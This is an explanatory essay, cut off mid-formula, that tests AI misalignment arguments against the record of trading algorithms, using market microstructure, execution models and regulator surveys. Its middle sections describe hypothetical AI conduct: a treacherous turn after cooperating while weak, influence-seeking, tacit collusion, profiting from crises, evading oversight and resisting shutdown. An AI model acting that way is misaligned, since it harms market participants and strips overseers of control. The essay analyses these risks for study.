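# Do profit-maximizing trading algorithms show the harms that misalignment arguments predict?

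## How trading algorithms work and what they are built to maximise

In algorithmic trading, a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders. Such programs have traded in financial markets for about three decades, with little moment-to-moment human control. Pension funds, banks, brokers, hedge funds and specialist trading firms all use them. High-frequency trading (HFT) is a form of algorithmic trading that relies on extreme speed and holds positions for seconds or minutes.

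Writers on AI risk often cite trading algorithms as existing examples of misaligned optimisers, systems that effectively pursue the wrong goal. This can mean two things. An algorithm is *misaligned with its owner* if it does something the firm running it does not want, such as losing money through a fault. It is *misaligned with the public* if it serves its owner while harming other traders or the market. Judging either claim requires some knowledge of how a market handles orders and the goals builders give the programs.

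### The order book

A modern exchange lists standing offers to buy and sell in a *limit order book*. A limit order has a price and a size, such as "buy 300 shares at $50.00" (Rao, 2022, Stanford lecture slides). It stays in the book until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. A *market order* has only a size and trades immediately against the best standing offers. Electronic books process each order as soon as it arrives, under what Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls price-time priority. Under this rule, the order with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the earliest order trades first.

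Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Offers to buy (bids) | Offers to sell (asks) |
|---|---|
| 300 shares at $50.00 | 400 shares at $50.02 |
| 500 shares at $49.99 | 600 shares at $50.03 |
| 400 shares at $49.98 | 500 shares at $50.05 |
| 1,000 shares at $49.95 | 900 shares at $50.06 |

The bid-ask spread, the gap between the best bid and the best ask, is 2 cents. The mid-price, halfway between them, is $50.01. A trader who sells 100 shares with a market order receives $50.00 per share, and the best bid and ask don't change.

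A market order to sell 1,500 shares uses up three price levels and part of a fourth. It sells 300 shares at $50.00, 500 at $49.99, 400 at $49.98 and the last 300 at $49.95. The seller receives $74,972, which is $28 less than if all the shares had sold at the original best bid. The best bid is now $49.95, the spread has widened from 2 cents to 7, and the mid-price has dropped by 2.5 cents, although nobody has learned anything about the company.

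Other traders may then refill the empty levels with new bids, so that the price recovers, or they may suspect that the seller knew something and bid less from then on. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, a 2026 paper on simulated markets, therefore splits the cost of a trade into a temporary part, which reverts once the order is complete, and a permanent part, which reflects the information in the trade. Both depend on the order's size relative to the available volume, the asset's volatility and the speed of trading. A market is *liquid* if a trader can sell a large amount quickly and cheaply without moving the price. But the owners of standing orders can cancel them before anyone trades, so the liquidity visible in the book may disappear.

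### The main kinds of algorithm

A *market-making* algorithm quotes both a buying and a selling price and earns the difference. It uses the order book, recent trades and its own inventory to set how far from the mid-price it quotes, then places limit orders on both sides and keeps cancelling and replacing them. By the late 2000s, according to Aldridge, HFT firms had taken over this business on most trading venues. A market maker runs the risk that its inventory will lose value and that the trader on the other side knows more than it does.

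An *arbitrage* algorithm takes in the prices of related assets, such as one share listed on two exchanges, or a futures contract and the shares it tracks. If the gap between the prices exceeds the cost of trading, it sends orders to buy the cheaper asset and sell the more expensive one. A *latency arbitrage* algorithm profits by trading against a quoted price before the trader who posted it can update it in response to public news.

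*Trend-following* algorithms use past prices to judge whether a recent movement is likely to continue, and send orders in the same direction. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a study by the Dutch financial markets regulator (AFM) of firms it supervises, gives a simple example of a rule that buys if the price has risen more than 1% over the past 10 seconds, on the assumption that it will keep rising. The opposite rule sells because the price has fallen, and so adds to the fall.

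An *execution algorithm* splits an investor's large order into small ones over time. It takes an instruction, such as to sell a million shares by Friday, and uses market data to decide how much to trade in each interval. One common design aims to match the volume-weighted average price, so that the client pays or receives roughly the market's average price over the period. The AFM distinguishes execution algorithms from what it calls trading algorithms because a fund manager or another program makes the investment decision for them. In market making, arbitrage and trend following, the algorithm makes that decision itself.

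### What a market-making program maximises

A market maker that cared only about expected profit could let its inventory pile up, since in a market with no predictable direction a large holding is as likely to gain as to lose. Few owners would accept the swings. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, built the dislike of swings into the objective. Their program chooses its bid and ask so as to maximise

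E[ −exp( −γW ) ], with W = X + qS at the closing time T.

W is the final wealth, which is cash X plus an inventory of q shares valued at the mid-price S. E is the average over all the ways the market might go. γ (gamma) is the owner's risk aversion, and the exponential function makes a loss count for more than an equal gain.

The trade-off is easier to see for a program that holds q shares until closing time without trading. In that case the objective ranks positions by

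x + qs − ½ γ q² σ² (T − t),

where x is the cash now, s the mid-price now, σ (sigma) the volatility of the price and T − t the time left. The first two terms are the expected wealth. The last is a fine on inventory, and because q enters as a square, doubling the holding quadruples the fine. *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning*, a 2026 paper, explains why the two forms agree: when the final profit follows a normal distribution, the exponential objective reduces to expected profit minus a multiple of its variance.

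From this fine Avellaneda and Stoikov derive a *reservation price*, the program's private valuation of a share given what it already holds:

r = s − q γ σ² (T − t).

It lies below the mid-price when the program owns shares and above it when the program has sold shares it does not own. The program then places its two quotes around r, with a total spread of

γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) ln(1 + γ/k).

Here k measures how quickly the number of customers falls as a quote moves away from the mid-price. In the approximate solution, the spread does not depend on inventory, so holding shares shifts both quotes together.

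With their simulation settings (s = 100, σ = 2, γ = 0.1, k = 1.5, T = 1), the program bids $99.15 and asks $100.85 if it starts with no inventory. If it starts with two shares, the reservation price is $99.20, so it bids $98.35 and asks $100.05. The next customer is then much more likely to buy from it than to sell to it, so the inventory drifts back towards zero.

Avellaneda and Stoikov compared this strategy, over 1,000 simulated runs, with one that used the same average spread but ignored inventory. The strategy with the inventory fine earned 65.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6, while the other earned 68.4, with a standard deviation of 12.7. The owner therefore gives up about 5% of the average profit to roughly halve its standard deviation. At γ = 1, the setting for a very cautious owner, the strategy with the fine earned 31.4 on average and the other earned 44.0. As γ approaches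 zero, the two strategies become identical.

"Profit-maximising" is therefore shorthand for maximising profit minus a penalty for risk, and the owner sets how heavily risk is penalised. The formula has no term for other traders' losses or for the state of the market. The program also can't manipulate the price in the model, because the mid-price moves at random whatever the program does. On a real exchange, quotes and trades do influence other traders, so that safeguard is absent.

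### What an execution program minimises

The standard execution objective contains no profit at all. Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, a working paper that the *Journal of Risk* later published, considered an investor who must sell X shares by time T. Selling fast pushes the price down. Selling slowly leaves the investor exposed to price changes in the meantime. Their program chooses the schedule x that minimises

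E(x) + λV(x).

E(x) is the expected cost of the sale in dollars, measured against the value of the shares at the starting price, and V(x) is the variance of that cost. The parameter λ (lambda) is again the client's risk aversion, meaning how many dollars of extra expected cost the client will accept to reduce the variance by one unit.

To calculate the two terms, divide the time into N intervals of length τ (tau). Let nₖ be the number of shares sold in interval k, and xₖ the number still unsold at its end. For a straightforward sale,

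E(x) = ½pX² + εX + (h/τ) Σ nₖ²

V(x) = σ²τ Σ xₖ²

where Σ means the sum over all the intervals. The coefficient p is the permanent price drop per share sold, and its total cost is the same for every schedule. The fixed cost per share, ε (epsilon), is about half the bid-ask spread. The coefficient h stands for temporary impact, with a small correction for the permanent kind. Because the slices nₖ enter as squares, large slices are disproportionately expensive and equal ones are cheapest. Unsold shares enter the variance as squares too, which argues for selling early.

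Almgren and Chriss illustrate this with a million shares at $50, to be sold within five days, in a stock whose typical daily volume is five million shares. Working their example through the formulas gives these results:

| Schedule | Shares sold on days 1 to 5 (thousands) | Expected cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slices (λ = 0) | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | $662,500 | $1.04 million |
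| Moderate caution (λ = 0.000001) | 458, 252, 142, 86, 62 | $911,000 | $603,000 |
| Everything on day 1 | 1,000, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $2.56 million | 0 |

The zero in the last row arises because the model counts price risk only from one day to the next.

An execution algorithm's objective does not reward buying low or selling high. If a client sells a share and its price doubles the following week, the client has missed a large gain, but the program has still met its objective. Evidence about execution algorithms therefore bears on what happens when a program carries out an instruction cheaply and literally, rather than when it pursues profit.

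The schedule also does not respond to events. Almgren and Chriss show that if price changes are independent of one another, recalculating halfway through produces the same plan, so the program can set the size of every sale before making the first. They warn that any such plan is vulnerable to unanticipated events, and that the best protection is to watch the market actively and react quickly. The objective does not include this monitoring, so somebody has to add it, either by writing a further rule or by having a person watch the market.

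Researchers still compare new methods with the Almgren–Chriss model. In *Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning*, a program trained by trial and error matched the model's schedule when simulated price changes were independent, and beat it when past changes helped predict future ones. The monetary value of this advantage is less clear. In variants of their million-share example, Almgren and Chriss estimated that exploiting such patterns would gain between $19 and $2,571 a day. They judged the gain significant for institutions only when the stock was extremely liquid and the pattern extremely strong.

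Small changes to the objective can matter more than the learning method. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, tested a reward that penalised volatility at the same rate in every period, a plausible way to represent a cautious seller. The trained program never sold everything at once, even with risk aversion set so high that an immediate sale made sense. Letting the penalty vary over time restored the expected range of behaviour, from equal slices for a client indifferent to risk to a single sale for an extremely cautious one. The result comes from simulation, but it clearly shows how an objective can fail to capture what its owner would want.

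### How much trading is algorithmic

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, interprets algorithmic trading broadly in guidance published in February 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of the order, even when a person intervenes. On this reading, a fund manager who decides to sell and hands the order to a broker's execution program is an algorithmic trader.

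RegAlert's *AFM Market Watch 8* (2023) reports the Dutch regulator's estimate that algorithms account for 74% of transactions in the Netherlands, most of them by non-Dutch firms. In India, algorithms account for over half of cash market volume on the National Stock Exchange and around 40% on the BSE, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*. The share has grown fourfold in a decade, while use by retail investors remains in single digits.

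HFT accounts for a much larger share of orders than of completed trades. An older ESMA study of 100 actively traded stocks in nine European countries, summarised in WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*, attributed about 60% of orders to HFT but only 22% of the value traded. A market maker that keeps replacing its quotes sends many orders for each one that trades.

The Dutch and Indian figures cover algorithmic trading in general, including programs that carry out decisions people have made. These percentages therefore do not measure how much of the market consists of autonomous profit-seeking algorithms.

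### Rules, predictions and learned actions

An objective such as Avellaneda and Stoikov's specifies what a firm wants to maximise, but the program used to pursue it may contain no machine learning. The AFM explains the options with a very simple algorithm that sends a buy order if it predicts the price will be higher one second from now. The options differ in where that prediction comes from.

With a *hand-written rule*, experienced traders choose the signals and thresholds, as in the 1% trend rule above. With *supervised learning*, the firm trains a statistical model on many past situations and the price changes that followed. Training adjusts the weight on each signal to improve the model's forecasts. The AFM's example uses a thousand signals. The forecast may be hard for a person to explain, but the programmer still writes the rule that turns it into a trade, such as buying when the forecast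 is for a price rise.

*Reinforcement learning* removes that last restriction. The program improves its actions by trial and error to increase a reward, such as profit or low execution cost. In the AFM's illustration, a market maker's program can place its next buy order at any of 100 price levels, and it picks the fifth-best because that choice contributed most to past profitable runs. The programmer supplies the possible actions and the reward, but does not know beforehand which action the program will take. Arguments about misaligned optimisers apply most directly to this kind of program, because it can learn behaviour that nobody programmed.

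In 2022, the AFM studied a group of Dutch high-frequency trading firms through questionnaires and interviews and found no reinforcement learning in use. Between 80% and 100% of the firms' algorithms for shares and futures had a machine-learning component. Almost all of it was supervised learning that predicted prices from the state of the order book, often with hundreds or thousands of signals, and the firms regularly updated the weights. The actions based on these predictions were hard-coded and limited to sending, changing and cancelling orders. The sample was small, and the AFM stresses that it is not representative of high-frequency trading in general.

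A wider survey from the first half of 2025 suggests some change. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026) covers 323 institutions, including 36 proprietary traders, which trade with their own money. Of these traders, 26 were using AI or planned to within a year. Among those 26, 65% used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices. Among institutions of all types that used machine learning, 36 (80%) used supervised learning and 13 (29%) used reinforcement learning.

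Those 13 firms are the best evidence that reinforcement learning has moved beyond research at Dutch financial firms, but the survey does not show that any of them lets it place live orders. Firms have reasons to hesitate. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, a 2025 paper on trade execution, says it is still unclear what reinforcement learning programs can learn in realistic markets, where their own trades move the price. Historical records do not show how other traders would have responded to a program's orders, and training on a live exchange costs the firm money when the program makes mistakes.

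Brokers make more modest use of machine learning in execution. They use it to estimate market impact, which is "notoriously hard to model", and to divide large orders among venues and trading periods, according to an ESMA paper summarised in The TRADE's *Traders are turning to AI to manage market impact on large orders*. AI agents can act for a user with little or no human intervention, but 78% of the institutions in the AFM's 2025 survey had no plans to introduce them within a year.

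## What misalignment arguments predict about trading algorithms

Writers on AI risk draw different conclusions about programs whose objectives leave out other people's losses. Some expect these programs to damage the firms that run them, while others expect them to serve those firms well and damage everyone else. Some of the best-known arguments concern systems that nobody has built yet, and mention trading only as an illustration or not at all.

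### Aligned with whom

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system *directly aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on others. It is *socially aligned* if its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone it affects. In their example of a direct alignment failure, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves out race to avoid bias, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its results are biased anyway. In their example of a social alignment failure, Mark's recommendation system keeps people on a social network longer, as he intended, but also polarises them, and he doesn't change it when he finds out.

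If a trading algorithm is misaligned with its owner, the owner is in Ted's position and needs a better program. When the algorithm is misaligned with the public, its owner is in Mark's position. He already has the program he wants, so somebody else has to restrain him through law, regulation or social pressure.

Owners also have a reason to correct direct failures that they lack for social ones, since direct failures cost them money. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models how far economic pressure of this sort goes. In his model, a firm gives an AI agent computing capacity A. The agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing evaluation tests without solving the real problem, and uses the rest for production. It chooses b to maximise

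m(X) Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task. X is the total diversion across all firms. A higher X raises the risk of a loss that affects everyone, and m(X) is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep given that risk.

Diversion leaves less useful AI work, so firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable at the margin, which encourages the agent to return to production. But diversion also makes the common loss more likely, which lowers m(X) without changing f(b) and so makes useful work less attractive. Depending on the balance between these effects, the economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion.

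Pinter's formula is meant for AI agents in general, but it also helps classify trading programs. If the agent's only reward is the firm's profit, f(b) is zero, so the agent diverts nothing and the owner has no reason to complain. A simple profit-seeking trading program is close to that case. It can still harm other people, because Π counts only one firm's profit.

### The arguments in their authors' terms

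The boldest claim about trading, made in 2018, is that it is among the most realistic settings for an AI catastrophe. The argument is that trading programs are profitable long before they come near human intelligence, so firms will keep scaling them up, and one might pass the human level without anyone having planned it. Because trading is partly zero-sum, firms always have a reason to build a better program than their rivals, and the goal of making more money has no natural limit. A program that understood psychology, economics and technology would trade better, and the same knowledge would help it take control of events. The goal is also unusually easy to specify, because a designer can point to a bank balance, whereas a goal of making paperclips requires a definition of a paperclip. Plain reinforcement learning might therefore be enough, and a firm could reach superhuman ability without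 the safety methods that other developers need because their goals are vaguer.

Critics replied that the largest fortunes come from building companies around new products, which a program can't do until it is far more capable than trading requires. They doubted that high-frequency firms would use heavy machine learning, because it is slow, and noted that longer-term trading pits a program against some of the world's better human forecasters. But slowness need not rule out machine learning, because a slow learning system can tune, or even design, the fast program that does the trading. It is harder to see how a trading system would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, unless it was already a superintelligence and its builders had badly misjudged what they had built.

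The premise of a simple, unlimited goal also fits trading programs imperfectly, because an objective like Avellaneda and Stoikov's penalises risk as well as rewarding profit. But the penalty sets no upper limit on profit, so it would do little to reassure someone who worries about a far more capable program.

Bostrom (2014) makes a smaller claim in *Superintelligence*, using the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes. He argues that simple programs can interact in complicated ways that nobody foresaw. A sensible-seeming instruction can also rest on an assumption that normally holds, such as that heavy trading volume means a liquid market, and the program will keep following the instruction after the assumption fails. But automation also helped to end the crash, because the exchange had already installed an automatic halt, knowing that people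 would be too slow.

Bostrom calls his discussion of the Flash Crash a digression. He writes that the trading programs were not particularly intelligent and that the threat they created is "fundamentally different" from that of a superintelligence. Presenting the crash as a small AI catastrophe therefore goes beyond what he claims.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that machine learning is better at pursuing goals people can measure quickly than at achieving the things those measures stand for. The argument applies to any system that pursues profit, though Christiano does not discuss trading. Profit is a fair measure of what a company does for its customers as long as serving them is the easiest way to earn it. Christiano expects that, with enough optimisation, profit will come mostly from "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". In a financial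 market, the corresponding service is giving investors someone to trade with and prices that reflect what is known. A trading program earns money by providing this service, but could also earn it without doing so.

The second half of Christiano's argument concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well to gain it. Such systems would look useful and harmless until some shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, made recovery impossible. Then one automated system after another would fail, each failure making conditions more unusual for the rest. Before the shock, people really would be getting richer, so his argument predicts a good record in the early years.

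*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech Hall gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, comes closest to a forecast about trading itself. Hall separates *model failure*, where a program doesn't do what its builders asked, from *model misspecification*, where it does what they asked but they asked for the wrong thing. He then imagines two trading agents built on deep neural networks, which learn their own internal rules from very large amounts of data.

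"Val" estimates what an asset is worth and buys when the market price is lower. Hall worries that Val would be brittle. In a well-known experiment, changes too small for a person to see made a neural network confidently label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. A tiny movement in prices might likewise flip Val's signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and nobody watching could easily tell whether the program had made an error or found something real. Hall also suspects that Val and its rivals would become alike. Capital flows to the method that performs best, and once firms agree on the best design, they have little reason to pay for a different one. As more money goes into the same trades, each firm must borrow more to keep up its returns, which leaves all of them more exposed to unexpected events.

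"Flo" instead studies other traders to predict who is about to buy or sell, and trades on those predictions even if this pushes a price further from fair value. If Flo learned by trial and error among similar programs, it might come to compete less aggressively because doing so is more profitable, as learning programs did in a simulated market that Hall cites. It might also learn that it earns most in a crisis and act to make shocks larger, a tendency that could stay hidden on a normal day.

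Val might fail its owner, whereas Flo would pursue its profit target exactly as specified. Hall presents both as risks of future systems, not as a description of the market in 2024. By his account, the machine learning at Dutch trading firms that year was mostly linear and logistic regression rather than neural networks.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in 2025 that models may "identify and exploit weaknesses" of other firms and learn that stress is profitable, according to the news report *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall renewed his warnings about collusion, volatility and liquidity in November 2026. These warnings are about what autonomous agents could do, not about incidents that have happened.

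Popular writing tends to describe the predicted harms as already happening. *The Alignment Problem*, an unsigned blog essay, calls today's trading bot "a corporation in a box, stripped of all human friction". It argues that corporations are restrained by employees who object, customers they need to keep and their own slow pace, while the bot has none of these restraints and can even profit from the flash crashes that damage its own market. The essay is right about speed but wrong about customers in the case of market makers, which earn nothing unless other people choose to trade with them.

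### Seven predictions

These arguments yield seven separate predictions, and a market could bear out some of them and not others.

*Average harm* is the broadest prediction. If profit is a poor proxy for a good market, then markets should get worse as programs get better at pursuing profit, even on ordinary days when nothing malfunctions. Loukides (2019) argues in *Maximizing paper clips* that the real danger is software that works properly and maximises the wrong thing.

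*Exploitation* means that some traders gain at the direct expense of others. Gizmodo's *The stock market is controlled by algorithms* quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who describes programs that detect a large execution algorithm by its trading pattern, buy the shares it is about to buy before it can, and sell them to it at a higher price. This could happen even in a market that is improving on average.

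*Runaway feedback* occurs when falling prices cause sales that push prices down further. It can happen even when every program works as intended. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that institutions seeking only to survive can set off fire sales and bank runs. The first to sell gets the best price, so a program that protects its owner sells early, and a faster program sells earlier. Similar programs make this worse. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

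A single number, the *feedback gain* g, describes how strong the effect is. It is the further price fall that one unit of price fall sets off through forced or automatic selling. If a price drops 2% for some outside reason, the next round of selling takes off another 2g%, the round after that 2g²%, and so on, for a total of

2% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 2% / (1 − g).

The total fall is 4% with a gain of 0.5 and 20% with a gain of 0.9. At a gain of 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the fall continues until new buyers arrive or the exchange halts trading. Programs that buy when prices fall reduce the gain, so algorithms could raise or lower it.

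*Failure in unfamiliar conditions* means that a program works while the market resembles the data it was built on, then does something foolish when the market changes. Val has this weakness, and Bostrom describes it in his point about instructions that are still followed after their assumptions stop being true.

*Manipulation* means creating a false impression of supply, demand or value to profit from other traders' reactions. The standard example is *spoofing*, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who studies trading agents, worries that AI systems will learn to manipulate markets.

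Flo's restrained competition is called *collusion*. Collusion is tacit when programs keep profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication, because each has learned that undercutting the others is less profitable in the long run.

*Resistance to being stopped, or pursuit of wider power*, is the prediction closest to the catastrophes that Bostrom and Christiano have in mind. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources; a trading program, for example, earns nothing once its owner switches it off.

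| Prediction | Misaligned with whom | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | The public | Trading costs and volatility hold steady or fall where algorithms take over |
| Exploitation | The public, in particular slower traders | Slower traders lose little to faster ones |
| Runaway feedback | The public, and often owners who sell near the bottom | The feedback gain stays well below 1 under stress, and crashes become no deeper or more frequent |
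| Failure in unfamiliar conditions | The owner first, then the public if losses spread | Programs cope with new conditions as well as human traders do |
| Manipulation | The public, and also the owner if the firm forbade it | Programs that could learn to manipulate, in markets where it pays, do not learn it |
| Collusion | The public, while owners gain | Learning programs in realistic markets arrive at competitive prices |
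| Resistance or power-seeking | The owner and the public | Programs with the means and the incentive to avoid a shutdown don't try |

Some evidence that looks relevant fails these tests. If a trader writes a program to spoof and it does, the program is misaligned with the public but has done what its owner intended. The case doesn't show that a program would start spoofing without being told to. Danielsson and Uthemann treat deliberate harm as a separate danger, malicious use, and expect its most common form to come from employees who stay just inside the law.

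A lack of prosecutions is weak evidence that trading algorithms aren't colluding or manipulating markets, because both are hard to see from outside. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that AI could easily evade oversight, and Hall wants firms to test whether a program has learned to comply with the rules or only to avoid getting caught. Calm markets are also weak evidence that feedback is absent, since Flo's tendency to amplify shocks would show only during a shock.

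The prediction that trading algorithms will resist being stopped is the hardest to test. A program with hard-coded actions, like those the Dutch regulator studied in 2022, has no action it could use to resist. Its stopping when its owner stops it is therefore very little evidence about whether it has an incentive to resist.

### The comparison with human traders

Markets crashed, and traders cheated and colluded, long before computers took part. To blame a harm on algorithms, one has to show that it is worse or more frequent than it would have been with human traders. Soon after the Flash Crash, MacKenzie wrote that it was not at all clear that automated trading was more dangerous than the human trading it was replacing, though he conceded that a like-for-like comparison is hard.

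Hall takes a human example of Val from his own career. In the mid-1990s the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included Nobel prize winners, applied the latest quantitative methods to what looked like free money, and its competitors hired mathematicians to do the same. The Russian crisis of 1998 brought the fund so close to collapse that the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. People were making the decisions, yet similar models, heavy borrowing and a shock from outside the data were enough to cause the near-collapse. Hall accepts that human traders, like Flo, can already profit from making a shock worse, which is one reason rules against market abuse exist.

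A fair test would follow the same market before and after algorithms arrived, or compare markets that adopted them early with similar ones that adopted them late. It would also have to account for other changes, such as new exchange rules and lower fees, and should treat the speed of a crisis separately from its cause. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems that face one another to run into the same problems as people do, including runs that begin because everyone fears that others will run. If a crisis that once took days now takes minutes, there is less time to intervene, even though the cause may be the same.

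Some versions of the argument don't have to pass this test. In *Our Skynet Moment*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly calls the financial market as a whole a rogue AI, but he blames the rule that companies must maximise shareholder value, which people chose and human managers carry out. On that view, harm by human traders confirms the argument, because the fault lies in the objective. But the argument then implies little about machines in particular. If people and programs do equal damage in pursuit of profit, that is a reason to worry about profit as a goal, but not to think that automating its pursuit makes things worse.

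### What a mostly safe record can show

Most of the predicted harms may turn out to be small or absent. Bostrom warned against taking comfort from such a result in a passage that also circulates separately as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots cause occasional accidents, which become rarer as the software improves. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then build a much more general system, test it in isolation, find that it behaves well, and release it, with disastrous results.

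The lesson was true of every system people had observed. It fails because a weak system with the wrong goal may have no better option than to cooperate, while a strong one has other options that serve its goal better. Bostrom calls the change from cooperating to pursuing those options a *treacherous turn*. It need not involve a long deception. In his example, an AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy gives helpful answers and earns money until it can put electrodes into the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The trading equivalent would be a program with the goal of raising an account balance, which trades well as long as trading is its only way to raise the balance.

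The opposing view is that a long safe record is evidence against the prediction. Bostrom himself lists what supporters of this view could say in his story: alarmists have been wrong repeatedly, the trend is clear, and the new system has passed its tests. Christiano suggests that early good behaviour might carry over because developers build new systems by gradually modifying successful ones, so a system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Loukides thinks that learning to control present systems is the only way to learn to control later ones. If no number of safe years could count against a prediction, the record of trading algorithms can't count in its favour either, and writers should stop citing flash crashes as support.

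Bayes' rule shows how far both sides can be right. It says that a record should change one's confidence in a prediction only to the extent that the record is likelier if the prediction is false than if it is true, or the reverse. In symbols, with H for the prediction and E for the record,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) P(H) / [ P(E given H) P(H) + P(E given not-H) P(not-H) ].

The numbers in this example are invented. In 20 years, no trading algorithm has caused a disaster, meaning an event that required a government rescue. One prediction is that current kinds of trading algorithms are disaster-prone, with a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. If that is false, the chance is 1% a year. The other prediction is that a far more capable trading system, able to anticipate what its overseers will do, would resist being stopped. Someone initially gives each prediction a probability of 50%.

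The chance of 20 clean years is 12% (0.9²⁰) if present algorithms are disaster-prone and 82% (0.99²⁰) if they are not. The overall chance of a clean record is halfway between, at 47%. The prediction about the more capable system barely changes this figure, because no such system was trading during the 20 years. There is a slight chance that weaker programs would have shown early signs, so we can assume the record has a probability of 46% if the prediction is true and 48% if it is false.

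| (Invented numbers) | Present algorithms are disaster-prone | A far more capable system would resist being stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the record | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the record if true | 12% | 46% |
| Chance of the record if false | 82% | 48% |
| Probability after the record | 13% | 49% |

The same 20-year record nearly settles one question but leaves the other as open as before. Someone who believes that weak and strong systems go wrong for the same reasons would choose different numbers for the last column, perhaps 24% and 70%. The record would then cut the probability of resistance from 50% to about 26%. Bostrom and the optimists he describes therefore disagree about how much present and future systems have in common, and counting more safe years will not resolve that disagreement.

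The evidence on how firms build their trading programs supports the narrow gap. Good behaviour by programs that follow fixed rules is weak evidence about systems that choose their own methods. Firms could come to build their programs differently. The Bank of England wrote in 2026 that the risks from advanced AI in finance are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms plan to deploy more of it. A record of programs with more freedom to choose their methods would be better evidence about the systems that Bostrom and Christiano fear.

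Predictions about rare harms are hard to test, even when they concern present algorithms. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical rich country suffers a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, and if each year is independent of the last, a country has about an even chance of going 30 years without one. Three decades of algorithmic trading is therefore a short time to judge whether algorithms make such crises more likely, though it is ample for judging trading costs, which researchers can measure every trading day.

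## Liquidity, trading costs and volatility on ordinary days

Average harm is the prediction that profit-seeking programs make markets worse even on ordinary days, and it is the easiest of the seven predictions to test. Most studies find that algorithms made trading cheaper and helped prices reflect news faster. The evidence on volatility is less favourable, and small companies' shares have generally benefited less than large companies' shares.

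### What a trade costs

Researchers measure the cost of a trade against the mid-price. Let p be the price of the trade, m the mid-price at that moment and m₅ the mid-price five minutes later. Let q be +1 if the trader who sent the market order was buying and −1 if that trader was selling. Then

effective half-spread = q(p − m) / m

price impact = q(m₅ − m) / m

realised half-spread = q(p − m₅) / m.

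The effective half-spread is what a trader pays for trading immediately, and it equals price impact plus the realised half-spread. Price impact is how far the price then moves in the trader's favour, which is a loss to the market maker on the other side. The realised half-spread is what the market maker keeps after that loss.

In the order book shown earlier, the best ask is $50.02 and the mid-price is $50.01. An investor buys 100 shares at $50.02. The table gives the cost per share, in cents and basis points (hundredths of a percent), for two possible mid-prices five minutes later.

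| | Mid-price moves to $50.015 | Mid-price moves to $50.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective half-spread | 1 cent (2 basis points) | 1 cent (2 basis points) |
| Price impact | 0.5 cents (1 basis point) | 2 cents (4 basis points) |
| Realised half-spread | 0.5 cents (1 basis point) | −1 cent (−2 basis points) |

The investor pays $1 above the mid-price in both cases. The market maker keeps 50 cents of it in the first case and loses $1 in the second. Spreads can therefore narrow either because market makers earn less or because they lose less to better-informed traders.

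Large orders move the price, so researchers measure their cost by the *execution shortfall*, the difference between the average price of the whole order and the price before it began. The earlier sale of 1,500 shares for $74,972 began when the mid-price was $50.01, so its shortfall was 5.7 basis points.

### Why self-interested market makers offer good prices

A market-making program's objective leaves out the customer's costs, so if customers do well, it is because market makers compete for their orders. Suppose a market maker spends 0.3 cents per share on technology and fees and loses another 0.5 cents on average to price impact. It profits from any half-spread above 0.8 cents. If one firm quotes 1.5 cents from the mid-price, a rival can quote 1 cent, and the exchange's priority rule sends the next market order to the rival. The first firm has to match that price or lose the business. Undercutting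 stops when the half-spread is close to 0.8 cents, or earlier if the exchange's minimum price step is too large.

A firm that reduces either cost can quote a better price and win more trades. Once its rivals have the same technology, most of the saving goes to investors. Christiano wrote that profit is a fair measure of how well a firm serves its customers as long as serving them is the easiest way to earn it. Competition between market makers can maintain that condition.

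Speed reduces the loss to price impact. A standing quote gives everyone else a free option to trade at that price, even after news has made it wrong. Linton and Mahmoodzadeh (2018), in *Implications of High-Frequency Trading for Security Markets*, approximate the value of this option, as a fraction of the share price, by

σ√τ / √(2π),

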